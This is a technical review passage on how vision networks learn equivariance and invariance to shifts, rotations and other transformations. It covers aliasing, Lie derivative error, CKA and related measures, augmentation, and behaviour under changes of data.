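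Pointwise nonlinearities, such as the activation functions after each convolution, cause aliasing even without downsampling. They are exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts because they act on each pixel separately. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel can cause errors because a nonlinearity creates new frequencies, which may be too high for the pixel grid. For example, squaring a wave of 3 cycles gives a constant plus a wave of 6 cycles, and a row of 8 pixels can represent 3 cycles but not 6. If the input moves half a pixel to the right, the squared values begin 0.15, 0.15, 0.85, 0.85, whereas shifting the original output gives 0.85, 0.85, 0.15, 0.15. Measures that use only whole-pixel shifts cannot detect this error.

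In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues analyzed layer by layer, much of the equivariance error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. Vision transformers first cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a unit called a token, using a convolution that moves a whole patch width at a time. This step was the largest source of error in vision transformers and in mixers, which replace the transformer's attention with fully connected layers. The remaining error was spread evenly over the other nonlinear operations.

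In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the equivariance error was almost the same for rotation, scaling and squeezes as for shifts. This supports aliasing as the common cause, since convolution is designed for shifts and not for the other transformations.

### Accuracy and equivariance

The 410 classifiers all date from 2022 or earlier. They include convolutional networks from VGG to EfficientNet, many vision transformers, and mixers. Gruver and colleagues measured the classifiers' equivariance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

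More accurate models had lower translation error, and the correlation was strong. Among models of equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than vision transformers or mixers. Rotation, shear and squeezes followed the same pattern, although nothing in training directly encourages invariance to squeezes. Gruver and colleagues suspect that accurate models learn to suppress aliasing, which would reduce the error for many transformations at once.

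#### Confidence and label agreement

Part of this trend could come from confidence, because the outputs are probabilities. With two classes, the probability p of the first class changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Because LEE squares the rate of change, a network whose confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers its LEE by a factor of about 83, even if its logits respond to shifts exactly as before.

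Two further results suggest that confidence is not the whole explanation. Flatter outputs should lower the error for every transformation, but Gruver and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and the error for brightening or stretching. They also found that shifting an image by ten pixels changed the predicted class less often in the more accurate models.

This count also has a weakness. If a model is right on a fraction a of the original images and on the same fraction of the shifted ones, its two predictions agree on at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the images. This minimum is 60% for a model with 80% accuracy and 80% for one with 90% accuracy. More accurate models therefore have a higher minimum agreement, whether or not they have learned anything specific about shifts.

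Results from Imamura and colleagues suggest caution in using LEE to measure robustness. They applied it to networks that separate music into vocals and instruments, with a change of sampling rate as the transformation. They divided LEE by the size of the output because it varied greatly with that size. The networks had trained at 32 kHz, and those that lost more quality at 8 and 16 kHz had lower normalized LEE, the opposite of what one would expect. Normalized LEE rose with the loss of quality only when they measured it on the component that does the separating.

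### Size, data and training

The correlation across the 410 models does not show what lowers the error. Other researchers built these models for their own purposes, and a newer model often has a new architecture, more parameters, more training data and stronger augmentation at once. Gruver and colleagues therefore compared smaller groups of models that differ in fewer ways.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied |
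|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with and without Blur-Pool | Rest of the architecture | Blurring before downsampling |
| XCiT vision transformers | Model family | Parameter count |
| EfficientNets | Model family | Depth, width and input resolution together |
| ResMLP Big, a network without convolution or attention | Architecture and size | Amount of training data |
| ResNeXt-50 | Architecture and size | Training procedure, including extra data in one case |

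Blur-Pool, a larger model, more data and a better training procedure each reduced the error. Gruver and colleagues describe the effects of size, data and training as much greater than that of Blur-Pool, but when discussing ResNeXt-50 they describe the decreases as on par with Blur-Pool's. Both descriptions support the cautious conclusion that changes other than architecture can help at least as much as this filter.

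The comparisons for ResMLP Big and ResNeXt-50 are the cleanest evidence that an architecture doesn't determine how equivariant a trained network will be. The two comparisons for model size are weaker because EfficientNets grow in three ways at once, and even within one family, larger models may have different training settings.

The result for ResNeXt-50 is surprising because much of the benefit of its improved training procedure comes from Mixup and CutMix, which have no obvious connection to shifts. Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes part of one into another. Some other training methods reduce the Lie derivative directly. Consistency regularization, for example, penalizes differences between a network's outputs on two randomly transformed copies of an image. If the copies have small shifts a and b, the outputs differ by about (a − b)Lf(x). Averaging the square gives 2s²‖Lf(x)‖²,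 where s² is the variance of the shifts, so the penalty is proportional to the squared Lie derivative.

#### Two sizes under one procedure

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) provide a better controlled comparison of size in *Alias-Free ViT*. They trained two XCiT models with the same number of layers, patch size and training procedure. They also trained a version of each that was modified to reduce aliasing, using a smaller batch size. The table gives the percentage of test images whose predicted class stayed the same after a random shift.

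| Model | Accuracy (%) | Same class, whole-pixel shifts (%) | Same class, half-pixel shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The larger standard model changed its prediction about half as often as the smaller one. This agrees with the 2022 result for the same family and with the lower symmetry variance of larger perceptrons on rotated digits. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger model is also much more accurate, which by itself makes its predictions change less often.

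Architecture had a larger effect. The small alias-free model was far more consistent than the large standard one, despite being less accurate. The 410 classifiers showed no difference between architectures, but nearly all of them allow aliasing, so this result does not extend to networks that suppress it throughout.

Michaeli and Soudry had to change most of the transformer's parts to make it alias-free. They replaced the single step that cuts out patches with several smaller ones and blurred the signal before each reduction in resolution. They raised the resolution before each activation function, so that the new frequencies it creates would not alias, and filtered those frequencies out afterwards. They also removed the positional encodings, which tell the network where each token lies, and changed the normalization layers, which had rescaled each token by a different amount. Training the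 larger model took 487 hours instead of 69.

Making XCiT-Nano alias-free raised its consistency under half-pixel shifts from 82.0% to 98.7% but left its accuracy almost unchanged. If greater equivariance were the reason accurate models are accurate, a gain that large should have helped. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for making pretrained networks more equivariant. The method improved segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel, for ViT and SegFormer but made it slightly worse for DINOv2.

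#### Realistic shifts and newer models

The shifts in the table are cyclic, so pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other, but a moving camera brings new content into view. Michaeli and Soudry imitated this by moving the crop taken from a larger image, and searched for the shift that did the most harm. The alias-free model remained the most robust. ViT-Base was the least robust, although it has 86 million parameters and the others have between 20 and 28 million. But when they shifted images by fractions of a pixel, ViT-Base did better than XCiT, Swin and CvT, so the ranking of architectures depends on the kind of shift.

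Convolutional networks can change their answer when an image shifts by one pixel, which researchers have known since at least 2018 (Azulay and Weiss, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*). Much larger training sets have not removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion images, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They used each network's internal representation to match each test image to the most similar of 1,300 pictures of the same class. For about 40% of test images, some one-pixel shift of the crop changed the match.

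The predicted class was much more stable. For 93% of images, DINOv2's predicted class stayed the same under every one-pixel shift. A representation can therefore vary a lot while the classification stays the same, which matters if another system uses the representation for a different task.

Shifman and Weiss also tested two sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The closest picture stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 59% of images with the smaller version and 66% with the larger. DINOv2 was slightly more accurate than the larger ConvNeXt (84.1% against 83.5%) but less stable, at 62%. AFC, a convolutional network designed to prevent aliasing, was stable for 90% of images but only 74.9% accurate.

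DINOv3 may be less translation-equivariant than its predecessor, DINOv2, in one respect. In a translation-equivariant network, a patch keeps its features when it moves. *INSID3* (2026) found that DINOv3's features depend strongly on a patch's coordinates, so a point in one image can match unrelated content at the same place in another. This bias was much weaker in DINOv2. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), DINOv3 uses a different positional encoding, ostensibly to keep position out of the features. These findings are a reason not to extrapolate the 2022 trend to newer and larger models, although they are not measurements of LEE.

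### Training data against architecture

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, had already compared architecture, training and augmentation directly. They used one convolutional network, ResNet18, and one vision transformer, and compared trained networks with untrained ones. Their measure uses the embedding, the activations just before the final layer:

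invariance = (b − d)/b,

where d is the distance between the embeddings of an image and its transformed copy, and b is the distance between the embeddings of two unrelated images. If d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the invariance is 0.8. Dividing by b prevents a network from scoring well just because it places all images close together.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts. The vision transformer was more invariant than the ResNet18 before training, and slightly more so afterward. The untrained ResNet18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant, as expected from convolution. Standard augmentation increased shift invariance a little further and had almost no effect on scale invariance.

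Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the data are the main source of invariance. The comparison between trained and untrained networks supports the weaker claim that training matters more than the choice between these two architectures. To isolate the effect of the data, one would have to train the same network on photographs with and without a particular kind of variation.

They have indirect evidence about the data. For pairs of images from the same class, they transformed one image and checked whether its embedding moved closer to the other's. Training was more likely to have increased invariance to the transformations that did this best for a class. Most of these transformations altered colour or lighting, not geometry. Rotation ranked first for velvet, wool and similar classes, which makes sense because cloth has no natural upright position. However, the embeddings came from a trained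 ResNet18, so the ranking describes the variation in the photographs as that network represents it.

Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training reduced invariance to rotation and shear, while the 2022 study found that more accurate classifiers have lower error for both. These findings may be compatible, because the 2022 study compared trained networks with each other, not with untrained ones. The transformations also differed in size. Bouchacourt and colleagues applied visible rotations, whereas LEE measures the response at the very start of a rotation. A network could become less sensitive to a one-degree tilt while learning to distinguish an upright object from one on its side.

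### Fine-tuning on rotated digits

Rotation invariance helps only a little on ImageNet, so Gruver and colleagues also used a task that requires it. They took a vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of photographs (a masked autoencoder) and fine-tuned it on rotated MNIST for 100 passes through the data. They compared its test error with published results for networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

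| Network | Rotation symmetry | Misclassified test digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E(2)-CNN | Built in | 0.68 |
| RotEqNet | Built in | 1.09 |
| Fine-tuned masked autoencoder | Learned | 1.14 |
| TI-Pooling | Built in | 1.2 |
| ORN | Built in | 1.54 |
| H-Net | Built in | 1.69 |
| G-CNN | Built in | 2.28 |

The transformer did better than four of the six specialized networks, but it made about 68% more errors than the best one, E(2)-CNN. The comparison does not isolate the effect of built-in symmetry, because the transformer also benefited from pre-training on photographs.

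Test error is a reasonable proxy for invariance here because two predictions for the same digit at different angles can disagree only if at least one is wrong. The transformer's error at random angles is 1.14%, so its predictions at two random angles can differ for at most about 2.3% of digits. This bound applies only to digits like those in the test set and only to the predicted class, since the probabilities can still change with the angle.

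### From training images to medical images

Gruver and colleagues tested how far learned equivariance carries over to other images by measuring LEE on ImageNet's training and test images, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and on two medical datasets, one of tissue samples and one of retinas. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the error grew further as the images became less like the training data. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and vision transformers, so convolution did not visibly help equivariance carry over.

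Overfitting is a likely cause of the gap between training and test images, but differences in confidence could also produce it. Networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on, which lowers the derivatives of the probabilities. An ImageNet classifier has no correct class for a slide of tissue, and if its probabilities are spread over many classes, they will respond more strongly to any change in the logits.

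The error also depends on the images. By the aliasing formula, the same layer produces more error on an image with more fine detail, and tissue and photographs differ in how much fine detail they contain. Measuring the error of an untrained network with the same architecture on the same images would help separate this effect from a failure of the learned symmetry to generalize.

In medical imaging, suitable training images and augmentation can make a network more invariant. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, compared twelve models trained on tissue images. Those trained with rotated copies had significantly more rotation-invariant representations.

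Size alone predicted robustness poorly in a similar set of models. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology models and two ordinary convolutional networks under eleven kinds of change, including rotation, cropping, noise and staining. The correlation between parameter count and average performance under these changes was between 0.15 and 0.55, depending on the dataset, and performance stopped improving beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. The average is a classification score across all eleven changes, so it doesn't measure rotation invariance separately. Rotation and the other geometric changes reduced performance the least, which leaves larger models little room to improve there.

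## Measuring equivariance in hidden layers

When an image rotates, the mask of an object in it should rotate too, but nothing specifies how the features in a hidden layer should change. Training fits only the final output to the labels, so the hidden activations can respond to a rotation in any way the later layers can use.

Computing LEE, the average squared Lie derivative, requires a rule for how features should change when the input turns. Gruver and colleagues assumed that each channel of a hidden layer (one of its feature maps) turns like a picture. Suppose that two channels hold the eastward and northward parts of a wind arrow at every point of a map. If the wind blows east everywhere, the channels hold (1, 0). Turning the map 90° counterclockwise makes the wind blow north, so they should now hold (0, 1). Turning each channel like a picture moves the arrows without turning them, so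 the rule gives (1, 0). A layer that computes the wind perfectly would therefore have an error √2 times as long as the arrow.

### Fitting the missing rule

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimated from data how a layer's features change when the image is transformed. For features φ(x) and a transformation g, they looked for a map M with φ(g·x) ≈ Mφ(x) for every image x. If φ is invertible, such a map always exists, because one can reconstruct the image from its features, transform it and compute the features again. The existence of a map is therefore weak evidence of equivariance, so they also required M to be simple, in practice linear.

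They tested AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers. They transformed the images, inserted a linear map after one of these layers, and trained only that map to restore the correct classification. The map moves each position to its new place, then mixes the channels within a small neighbourhood. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified, which was 0.43 for untransformed images.

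| Position of the map | 90° rotation | Vertical flip | Horizontal flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| After layer 1 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| After layer 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| After layer 5 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

After AlexNet's first layer, a linear map corrects almost all the damage caused by rotating the image 90 degrees. After the fifth layer, it corrects about two thirds, either because the layers in between have discarded some of the information or because recovering it takes more than a linear map. Horizontal flips need no correction because AlexNet is already nearly invariant to them.

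A map that fits a layer's features well may still produce features that the network cannot use. For vertical flips, maps trained to reproduce the features of the deeper layers had a lower reconstruction error than maps trained on the labels, but they led to more misclassified images.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) found such rules by inspecting individual neurons of InceptionV1, another convolutional classifier. Ten of its neurons detect curves, each at a different orientation. If the orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36° would move each neuron's activation to the next neuron, so the rule is a permutation of channels combined with a rotation of positions. The weights that build one detector are also roughly a rotated copy of the weights that build another. Later neurons combine the rotated curve detectors into circle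 detectors, which are invariant to rotation.

Finding these families by hand took a lot of work. Some are missing a member, and the copies are inexact. But they show that rotation can move activity between channels in an ordinary network, so the assumption behind LEE can fail there too.

### Normalized mutual information

Schlesinger and colleagues test whether the features of an image and those of its transformed copy determine each other, without assuming or fitting a rule that relates the two.

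Let Y be the features of a randomly chosen image and Y′ the features of the same image after the transformation g. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the average information in Y, in bits, and H(Y|Y′) is the part that remains unknown to someone who knows Y′. The mutual information is I = H(Y) − H(Y|Y′), and the normalized mutual information is

NMI = 2I / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

For example, if Y has four equally likely values, H(Y) is 2 bits. If Y′ reveals only whether Y is one of the first two values, H(Y′) and I are both 1 bit, and NMI is 2/3. If Y′ is Y with the four values renamed, I is 2 bits and NMI is 1.

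An equivariant layer has an NMI of 1. Equivariance means that Y′ = ρ(g)Y for some invertible transformation ρ(g) of the features, so Y and Y′ determine each other. Both conditional entropies are then zero, so I = H(Y) = H(Y′) and NMI = 1. This holds whatever form ρ(g) takes, so an NMI below 1 rules out equivariance for every choice of ρ(g).

#### The Sobel filter

The horizontal Sobel filter responds to changes in brightness from left to right. The rows of its weights are (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). On an edge with −1 in the left column and 1 in the right column, its response is 8. Rotating the edge by a half turn puts the bright side on the left, and the response becomes −8. After a quarter turn instead, each row is constant and the response is 0.

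Schlesinger and colleagues applied this filter to all 65,536 possible 4×4 images with pixel values of −1 or 1. They reduced each output to two levels and summed it over the four quadrants. NMI was 1 for the half turn, because the resulting sign change loses no information. A test for whether the output simply rotates with the image would have reported a large error. NMI was 0.195 for the quarter turns, because the filter measures left-right changes in one image and up-down changes in the other. The Laplacian, a filter whose weights look the same after a quarter turn, had an NMI of 1 at every angle.

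#### Loss of contrast at high precision

The quadrant sums are essential to this experiment. With all 16 pixels and no filter, every image is its own symbol. Each image then determines its partner even when the pairing is random, so the mutual information is 16 bits for both random and rotated pairs. With the Laplacian at full precision, there were 45,707 different outputs, and random pairs shared 14.4 bits. With the quadrant sums, there were 486 different outputs, and random pairs shared 0.8 bits, while rotated pairs shared 7.3 bits.

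The activations of a real layer are continuous, so almost every input has unique features. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish an equivariant layer from a random pairing, and estimating it would also require the full distribution of the activations.

### Centered kernel alignment

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarities between inputs. Take n images, subtract the mean from their features, and form the n×n matrix K of dot products between the feature vectors of every pair of images. Do the same for the transformed images to get K′. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as lists of n² numbers:

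CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

The cosine runs from 0 to 1. If the layer is equivariant and ρ(g) is orthogonal (it preserves lengths and angles), then ρ(g)yᵢ · ρ(g)yⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ for every pair of images, so K′ = K and the cosine is 1. Permutations of channels, changes of sign and rotations of wind arrows are all orthogonal.

Other invertible rules can lower CKA even though they lose no information. For example, if four images have features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the transformation triples the second feature, CKA is 0.78. Schlesinger and colleagues justify the restriction to orthogonal rules by a theorem that every representation of a compact group, such as the rotations, becomes orthogonal after a suitable linear change of the feature coordinates. Training need not produce those coordinates, but they assume that it approximately does. They add that departures from orthogonality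 should largely cancel in a comparison between two networks of the same architecture, which holds only if augmentation does not itself change how far the rule is from orthogonal.

A more drastic test replaced each distinct output of the Laplacian with a randomly chosen one, never giving two outputs the same replacement. Mutual information stayed at its maximum, but CKA fell almost to the level of random pairs. By the strict definition, CKA's low score is a false alarm, but not a serious one, because later layers could make little use of outputs scrambled in this way.

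Squared features are a more realistic difficulty. A matrix acting on the features v can turn v₁ into a sum such as v₁ + v₂. The square of that sum contains the product v₁v₂, so no matrix can describe how the squares alone transform. CKA was 0.74 on exactly equivariant features that included squares, compared with 0.007 for the Sobel filter. CKA still separated the two, but the 0.74 does not measure how equivariant the features were.

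#### Where LEE fails

The architecture of a steerable network guarantees equivariance, and its features turn like the wind arrows. Schlesinger and colleagues built several of these networks for images, each equivariant to a different set of rotations, and measured the error at every half degree of rotation. The CKA error, 1 − CKA, fell to zero at the angles built into each network. LEE failed to detect the symmetry in any of them, even the one designed for all rotations.

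They also compared networks on point clouds (sets of points in the plane). Here they divided the size of the Lie derivative by the size of the features, and LieGG's symmetry variance by the effect of the largest singular value. In every column, lower values mean more equivariance.

| Network | LEE | Symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rotation symmetry | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
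| Perceptron, augmented | 0.370 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Perceptron, not augmented | 0.641 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Perceptron, untrained | 0.252 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

LEE ranks the exactly equivariant network last. A vector that rotates with the input changes at a rate equal to its length, which would explain why this network's ratio is almost exactly 1. The Lie derivative would be zero with the correct rule for how features transform, so the error comes from the assumed rule. The untrained network ranks first because its features are nearly constant, with an input gradient over 700 times smaller than those of the other networks. CKA avoids this problem by subtracting the mean.

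#### Small errors that CKA misses

LEE is better suited to measuring aliasing, the main source of error in the image classifiers of the previous section. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated the input of a steerable network by about 115° and reduced the resolution of its feature map. This raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, or to only 0.153 when they blurred the map first. CKA was about 0.999 in all three cases.

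For example, suppose one feature has variance 1 and is invariant, while another has variance 0.1 and takes unrelated values after the transformation. The features then change by about 43% of their typical size, but CKA is still 0.99 because high-variance features dominate the dot products. The cosine of a small angle φ is also about 1 − φ²/2, so when the error is small, 1 − CKA shrinks roughly with its square. The fivefold difference between the augmented and ordinary perceptrons in the table may therefore correspond to only about a 2.2-fold difference in error.

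### Separating equivariance from invariance

CKA is 1 both for a layer that ignores rotation and for one whose features rotate with the input. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores that distinguish these cases, the subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores.

One method puts a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per position and one column for each channel of each image, and puts the activations for the transformed images in a second matrix. It removes minor variation with a singular value decomposition, then uses canonical correlation analysis to find successive pairs of weightings. Each pair has one weighting of the positions in each matrix, chosen so that the two weighted sums rise and fall together across the columns. The equivariance score is the average correlation over these pairs. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by the cosine between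 the two weightings before averaging.

If a quarter turn moves the top right corner to the top left, a weight on the top right in the original matches a weight on the top left in the rotated copy. The correlation is 1, but the weightings do not overlap, so this pair adds 1 to the sum for equivariance and 0 to the sum for invariance. (The published formula compares the weightings in the coordinates of two separate decompositions, so one should convert them back to positions first.)

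The weightings can move activity between positions but not between columns. SEIS therefore fails on steerable networks, where Schlesinger and colleagues found that it treats mixed channels as lost information. For the same reason, it could understate the equivariance of InceptionV1's curve detectors, whose channels permute. SEIS also requires a grid of positions, which point clouds lack.

### Which layers augmentation changes

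Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 photographs and tested it with rotations of up to 15° and slight shifts and rescalings. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. They measured this timing in standard training, so it does not show whether augmentation takes effect as early.

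Augmentation with the same kinds of transformation raised both scores:

| Network and layer | Score | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, deeper layers | Equivariance | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Classifier, deepest layer | Invariance | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Segmentation, end of encoder | Invariance | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Segmentation, early decoder | Equivariance | 0.44 | 0.63 |

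The encoder of a segmentation network compresses the image, and the decoder turns the result into a full-sized mask. Augmentation made the encoder more invariant but mainly raised equivariance in the decoder, which has to put the mask in the right place. The gain of 0.13 in the classifier's deepest layer is somewhat uncertain, because that layer scored 0.34 in the experiment on training time and 0.28 in this one.

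The two deeper versions, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, had the same pattern across layers and the same response to augmentation. In a pretrained vision transformer, by contrast, the equivariance score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 and then fell to 0.47, while the invariance score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. The transformer's predictions were not necessarily less invariant, because SEIS leaves out the class token, the extra token that gathers information for the prediction, and the remaining tokens can retain information about position.

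Schlesinger and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks: recognizing images, colouring greyscale photographs, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, on grids and on point clouds. For each task, they trained several architectures without built-in rotation symmetry, with ten random seeds. Augmentation raised CKA in the final layer on most tasks but not on colouring. They suggest that colouring relies more on texture than on position, but they did not test this separately.

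A higher CKA is not always better, because neither task is fully symmetric under rotation. Warm fluid rises in the fluid task, and the stress task includes a coupling along one fixed direction. CKA also measures how consistently the features respond to a rotation, not how accurate the predictions are, so a network could have a high CKA and still predict the wrong flow.

Augmentation also changes the representation as a whole. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) compares hidden layers using a distance that ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and rescalings of the features. Stronger augmentation moved the representation along a regular path, and different kinds of augmentation moved it in different directions.

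### What a score of 1 leaves open

Equivariance requires an NMI of 1, and also a CKA of 1 if the rule is orthogonal, but neither score is enough to establish a particular symmetry. If a layer gave every image a random serial number, an image's number would determine its rotated copy's number, so NMI would be 1, but the rule connecting them would be a table with one entry per image. A CKA of 1 is a stricter condition because a single rotation or reflection of the centred features, up to scale, must match all the sampled images. The same transformation may still fail on other images.

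Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, shows that a rule exists exactly when any two inputs with the same features still have the same features after both are transformed. If a layer keeps only the first of two numbers and the transformation swaps them, no rule exists, because the layer has discarded the number that becomes first after the swap. When the condition holds for all inputs and transformations, the rules automatically combine in the same way as the transformations. Sun also found that a random orthogonal map could score higher than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure but ruin the network's later computations. Like Lenc and Vedaldi's results, this is a reason to run the rest of the network on the transformed features.

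None of these scores yields a generator. Recovering one for a hidden layer again requires fitting, as Sun did for changes of hue, which form a circle like the rotations of the plane. In the vision networks Sun studied, features that completed one or two cycles accounted for 84–88% of the variation over a full cycle of hues. The corresponding rule leaves some coordinates fixed, turns one pair through the hue angle and another pair through twice that angle, so its generator has the blocks 0, J and 2J. An encoder trained to express features in these coordinates estimated the hue of unseen synthetic shapes with a median error of 3.4°. However, much of this structure was present without training, since under one protocol an untrained network scored 0.976 for it and a trained one scored 0.868.

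## Learned invariance when the input data change

The ImageNet classifiers in the earlier comparison were less equivariant on medical images than on photographs, but differences in confidence and fine detail could explain part of that gap. Small networks allow a more controlled test. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained perceptrons on transformed digits, compared three ways of making them invariant, and then gradually changed the digits into pictures of clothing. They concluded that data augmentation produces a different kind of invariance from the one weight-tying guarantees, and that this learned invariance fails quickly when the inputs change.

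### Three measures of invariance

A classifier can be invariant in its probabilities, in its logits, or in the parts of the image that determine its answer. Moskalev and colleagues measure all three, averaging over images x and transformations g.

The first measure is the change in the predicted distribution. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂, … for the original image and q₁, q₂, … for the transformed one, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. If the probability of the correct class falls from 1 to 0.74, the divergence is −ln 0.74, about 0.3.

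The logit error is ½‖f(x) − f(g·x)‖², where f(x) is the list of logits. It is stricter than a comparison of probabilities because it also counts changes that leave the probabilities the same, such as adding the same number to every logit. When the network is very confident, large changes in the logits can also have almost no effect on the probabilities. Suppose there are nine classes, and the correct one has a logit of 30 for the upright image and 20 for the rotated one, while all the other logits are 0. The logit error is 50, but the probability of the correct class is within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 for both images.

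The third measure compares saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the score of the correct class. Moskalev and colleagues compute the map for the transformed image, turn it back to the original orientation, and take the cosine between it and the map for the original image. A cosine of 1 means the same parts of the object mattered in both orientations.

Before comparing two saliency maps, the method drops every pixel below 90% of each map's maximum and slightly blurs the rest. This can exaggerate small differences. For example, if two distant spots have saliency 1 and 0.88 in one map, and 0.88 and 1 in the other, the cosine similarity of the maps is 0.99 before the cutoff. After the cutoff, each map keeps a different spot and the similarity is 0.

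### Weight-tying, augmentation and a penalty

Moskalev and colleagues trained five-layer perceptrons with 128 units per layer and about 230,000 parameters. Training took 300 passes over 10,000 digits, transformed either by quarter turns or by three cyclic shifts along the horizontal axis. They left out the digit 9 because a half turn makes it look like a 6.

All the networks were trained with data augmentation, and one version used nothing else. A second version also used weight-tying in the first layer, which applies the same weights to every transformed copy of the image and pools the results. The pooled result is the same whichever copy the network receives, so the later layers need no constraint. A third version had an ordinary architecture but added the logit error, multiplied by a constant, to its training loss. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

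| Transformation | Method | Accuracy (%) | Logit error | Distribution error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Weight-tying | 94.6 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation only | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Invariance penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Weight-tying | 96.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmentation only | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
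| Shifts | Invariance penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

Augmentation alone gave almost the same accuracy as weight-tying, but the logits changed a great deal. A logit error of 98.6 corresponds to a typical change of 4.7 in each of the nine logits. The saliency maps barely overlapped for quarter turns, and Moskalev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network learned a separate set of features for each orientation. A plot of the last hidden layer is consistent with this interpretation, since different orientations of one digit often lay far apart, though still within the region for the correct class.

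The distribution error of 0.3 could come from a modest loss of confidence on every rotated digit, or from drastic changes in about 5% of the pairs. If the probability of the correct class falls from 1 to 0.0025, the divergence is about 6, so the average would be 0.3 if this happened in 5% of all pairs and the rest barely changed. The second pattern is more likely in a network that has trained for 300 passes and is confident about most digits.

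Moskalev and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty until the saliency similarity reached at least 0.95, so the penalty's similarity of 0.95 is not an independent result. The penalty's logit error is also low, but smaller logits alone would reduce that error. They would not change the cosine, so the penalty did more than shrink the logits.

### From digits to clothing

To simulate a gradual change in the data, Moskalev and colleagues interpolated between the digits and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A parameter β sets the mixture, with only digits at β = 0 and only clothing at β = 1. They did no further training, and measured how much the transformations changed the predicted distribution at each value of β.

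With augmentation alone, the distribution error rose rapidly even at small values of β, but it stayed low with weight-tying and with the penalty. The result for the penalty is more informative, because a weight-tied architecture gives an error of zero on any image, whereas nothing guarantees a low error with the penalty. However, a network that responds weakly to every change in its input would also have a low error on clothing. Dividing the error by the difference between the outputs for two unrelated images, as Bouchacourt and colleagues did with embeddings, would show whether this explains the penalty's low error.

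Accuracy is harder to interpret here because a network trained to classify digits has not learned to classify clothes, so its accuracy at β = 1 should be close to chance however invariant it is. At smaller values of β, the weight-tied networks kept more of their accuracy than those trained with augmentation alone. The penalized networks also kept more for shifts, but not for quarter turns. Moskalev and colleagues suggest this is because networks that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too.

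#### Other changes of dataset

Earlier experiments also found that learned invariance weakens on new data. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the outputs of augmented networks varied little over the orbits of familiar images but more over those of unfamiliar ones. The amount of variation also differed much more between random seeds on the unfamiliar images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* found that augmentation of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 mainly increased invariance on images prepared like the training images, for example with the same resizing and background.

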